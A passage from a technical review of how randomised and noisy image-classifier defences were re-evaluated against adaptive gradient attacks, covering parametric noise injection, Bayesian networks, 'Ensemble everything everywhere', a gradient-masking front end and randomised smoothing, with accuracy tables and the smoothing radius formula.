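Dhillon and Carlini (2020), a developer of the defence and one of its attackers, report in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the re-implementation mistakenly didn't average the predictions. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, it needed twice as many picks, which lets an activation of average size survive 86% of the time and leaves much less noise. The original attack was no longer effective against the correct version with 100 forward passes per prediction. Even after more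 than 10,000 steps, it pushed fewer than half of the images into the chosen wrong class at a budget of 0.031.

The correct version was still vulnerable to attack. Adversarial examples computed on the unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time, which is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and Carlini then ran the pruned network forward but took the gradient from the unpruned one, which kept the noise out of the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at the same budget. Averaging the noisy gradients had not lowered accuracy this far.

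One of the original experiments resembles backdrop more closely than the defence does. Dhillon and colleagues trained several ResNet-20 networks with dropout, switched dropout off, and attacked them. The networks were about as vulnerable as one trained without dropout. This suggests that dropout during training has little effect on vulnerability, although the attack was FGSM and the training schedules differed.

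### A noisy network that passes all five tests

Many developers of random defences have used the five signs of gradient masking as a checklist and concluded that their networks' robustness was real if none appeared. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much noise to use. Its developers had reported none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues rely on that report instead of repeating the tests.

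They adversarially trained networks with and without the noise, then attacked them with ten-step PGD. The table shows accuracy for one version of the method, which adds noise to the weights and learns one noise level per layer. The ResNet-50 used 100 ImageNet classes, and the DeiT-S, a vision transformer, used all 1,000. The attacker averaged over 25 draws for the ResNet-50 and 5 for the DeiT-S.

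| Network | Budget | No noise (%) | Noise, ordinary PGD (%) | Noise, averaged PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

The noise seemed to add as much as ten points, but with averaging, the noisy networks did worse than the ones without noise. The same was true of all 16 noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues tested. The gain from the noise was false, but adversarial training still gave these networks some real robustness.

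This kind of noise weakens an attack without stopping it, which is probably why the five signs didn't appear. Each gradient still points roughly the right way, so more steps and larger budgets still help. At 4/255, for example, the noisy ResNet-50 had 71.2% accuracy under FGSM and 60.6% under PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger, as is normal. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but warn that even this may not detect every case.

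### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. To classify an image, it draws several sets of weights and averages their predictions. Several papers claimed that this makes networks robust without special training. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the code, where it was public, for the claims that nobody had already refuted.

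MNIST networks whose weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, had a reported accuracy of 97.0% under 40-step PGD. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack, accuracy fell to 2.19%. For networks trained with variational inference, a faster approximation, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

The original attack had three faults. The code applied the softmax twice, which distorts the loss. Large logits caused numerical errors that made many gradients exactly zero, much as in the ballot classifiers. The attack also averaged the gradients of the separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction.

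The last fault is averaging the gradients of each random draw's loss instead of taking the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. Suppose three draws of a two-class network give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The average is 0.60, so the prediction is still right. The gradient of each separate loss is proportional to $1-p$, so averaging these gradients gives the third draw ten times as much weight as either of the others, although that draw is already wrong. The gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction weights each draw by $p(1-p)$, so the first two draws, which the attacker still has to change, each get 90 times as much weight as the third.

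Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. The next table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at prediction, and the other two Bayesian methods are forms of variational inference.

| Network | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 40 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
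| Variational, over weights | 94.8 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Variational, over functions | 93.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The Bayesian networks looked up to 20 points more robust than the deterministic one under FGSM, but the difference disappeared under PGD. Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference on MNIST or FashionMNIST. They could use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on a network with about 100,000 weights, so larger networks of that kind remain untested.

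They also tested whether a Bayesian network's uncertainty can be used to detect adversarial examples. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain ones first. Although the PGD attack was designed only to reduce accuracy, the attacked images had lower uncertainty than the clean ones, so the detector mostly rejected clean images. High confidence was therefore no more reliable a sign of safety in these networks than in deterministic ones.

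### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and newer defences

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them to one network. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. For each layer, CrossMax subtracts the highest score from all the scores. It then does the same for each class across the layers, and outputs the third-highest result for each class.

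Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. A good attack should then succeed on every image, but the original attack succeeded on only 60%.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Rows four to six each add to the attack in the row above.

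| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Adversarial examples from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging over draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple average lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, and adding basic averaging over draws lowered it by another five. Much of the false robustness therefore came from how the network combined its scores rather than from its noise. CrossMax passes each class's gradient through only a few of the layers' scores, which probably makes the gradient a poor guide to the whole network.

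Fort found a bug in the attack used in an earlier version of this re-evaluation. The bug made the perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, so that version reported even lower accuracy.

More recent papers show similar problems. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks at 4/255 reduced accuracy to below 10% on two networks defended by BaRT, which applies a series of random transformations to each image. That result comes from the developers of a rival defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, describes work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. They found that earlier evaluations had computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps.

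Some apparent gains remain after re-evaluation. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One failed once the attack got around its gradient masking, but another kept most of its accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reported 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a random network under 100 steps of PGD. Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected without masking. But the developers ran the evaluation themselves, and their PGD attack averaged over only five draws per step, whereas Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 for "Ensemble everything everywhere".

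### A deterministic network that masks its gradients

Gradients can still be masked when the noise is switched off. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut that carries the image past its layers, which usually helps gradients flow. They kept the classifier fixed and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

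With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combined network classified 91% of clean images correctly. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 88% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. But Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 1%, and PGD reduced it to 0% when the attacker took gradients from the classifier alone. The front end barely changes the image, so the classifier's gradient is a good substitute for the combined network's.

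Boytsov and colleagues found no numerical errors and got similar results on three datasets and several types of network. They don't explain how such a small amount of training has this effect. The front end may have learned to mislead the attack used in training, like the networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Training with backdrop doesn't reward this, because its loss contains no attacked images.

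The front end therefore shows that a deterministic network can learn to mask its gradients, but not that ordinary training is likely to cause masking. The ballot classifiers are better evidence for that, because some of them masked their gradients after ordinary training. *Busting the Paper Ballot* also reports that larger budgets didn't always make Auto-PGD more effective against a VGG-16.

Adding randomness to the front-end network made its masking harder to detect. Boytsov and colleagues trained three copies and picked one at random for every query. Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 1% to 74%, although an attack that bypassed the front ends still reduced it to 3%. Square Attack compares the network's outputs for slightly different images, which now came from different networks. AutoAttack's version for random networks contains no black-box attack, and RobustBench doesn't accept random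 networks.

Boytsov and colleagues point out that leaving a network in training mode, with dropout on, can accidentally make it random. Leaving backdrop's masks on would be less serious, because Square Attack would still get correct outputs and could reveal that the gradients were misleading.

### Noise with a proven radius

Randomised smoothing also uses noise at prediction, but its robustness doesn't depend on the attacker's gradient being wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier $f$ and define a new one by a vote over noisy copies of the image:

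$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\left(f(x + \xi) = c\right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result of the vote, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

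The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the observed probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the image by $\|\delta\|$ towards that boundary reduces the winning probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate distances in ordinary networks by assuming a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance whatever the shape of the original boundary.

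In practice, the defender estimates $p_A$ from a finite number of draws, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies of an image correctly. Then $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all classified correctly, the radius would be about 0.95. More draws at prediction help the defender here by making it possible to prove a larger radius, not by making the attack harder.

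The guarantees are small compared with the perturbation budgets in most experiments. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.62 covers all $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to about 2.8/255, well below the usual 8/255. Smoothing would also work with a network trained with backdrop, but the guarantee would apply to the vote, not to the network on its own. The radius would depend on how often the network classified images correctly under Gaussian noise, which is not determined by its test loss or its confidence on clean images.
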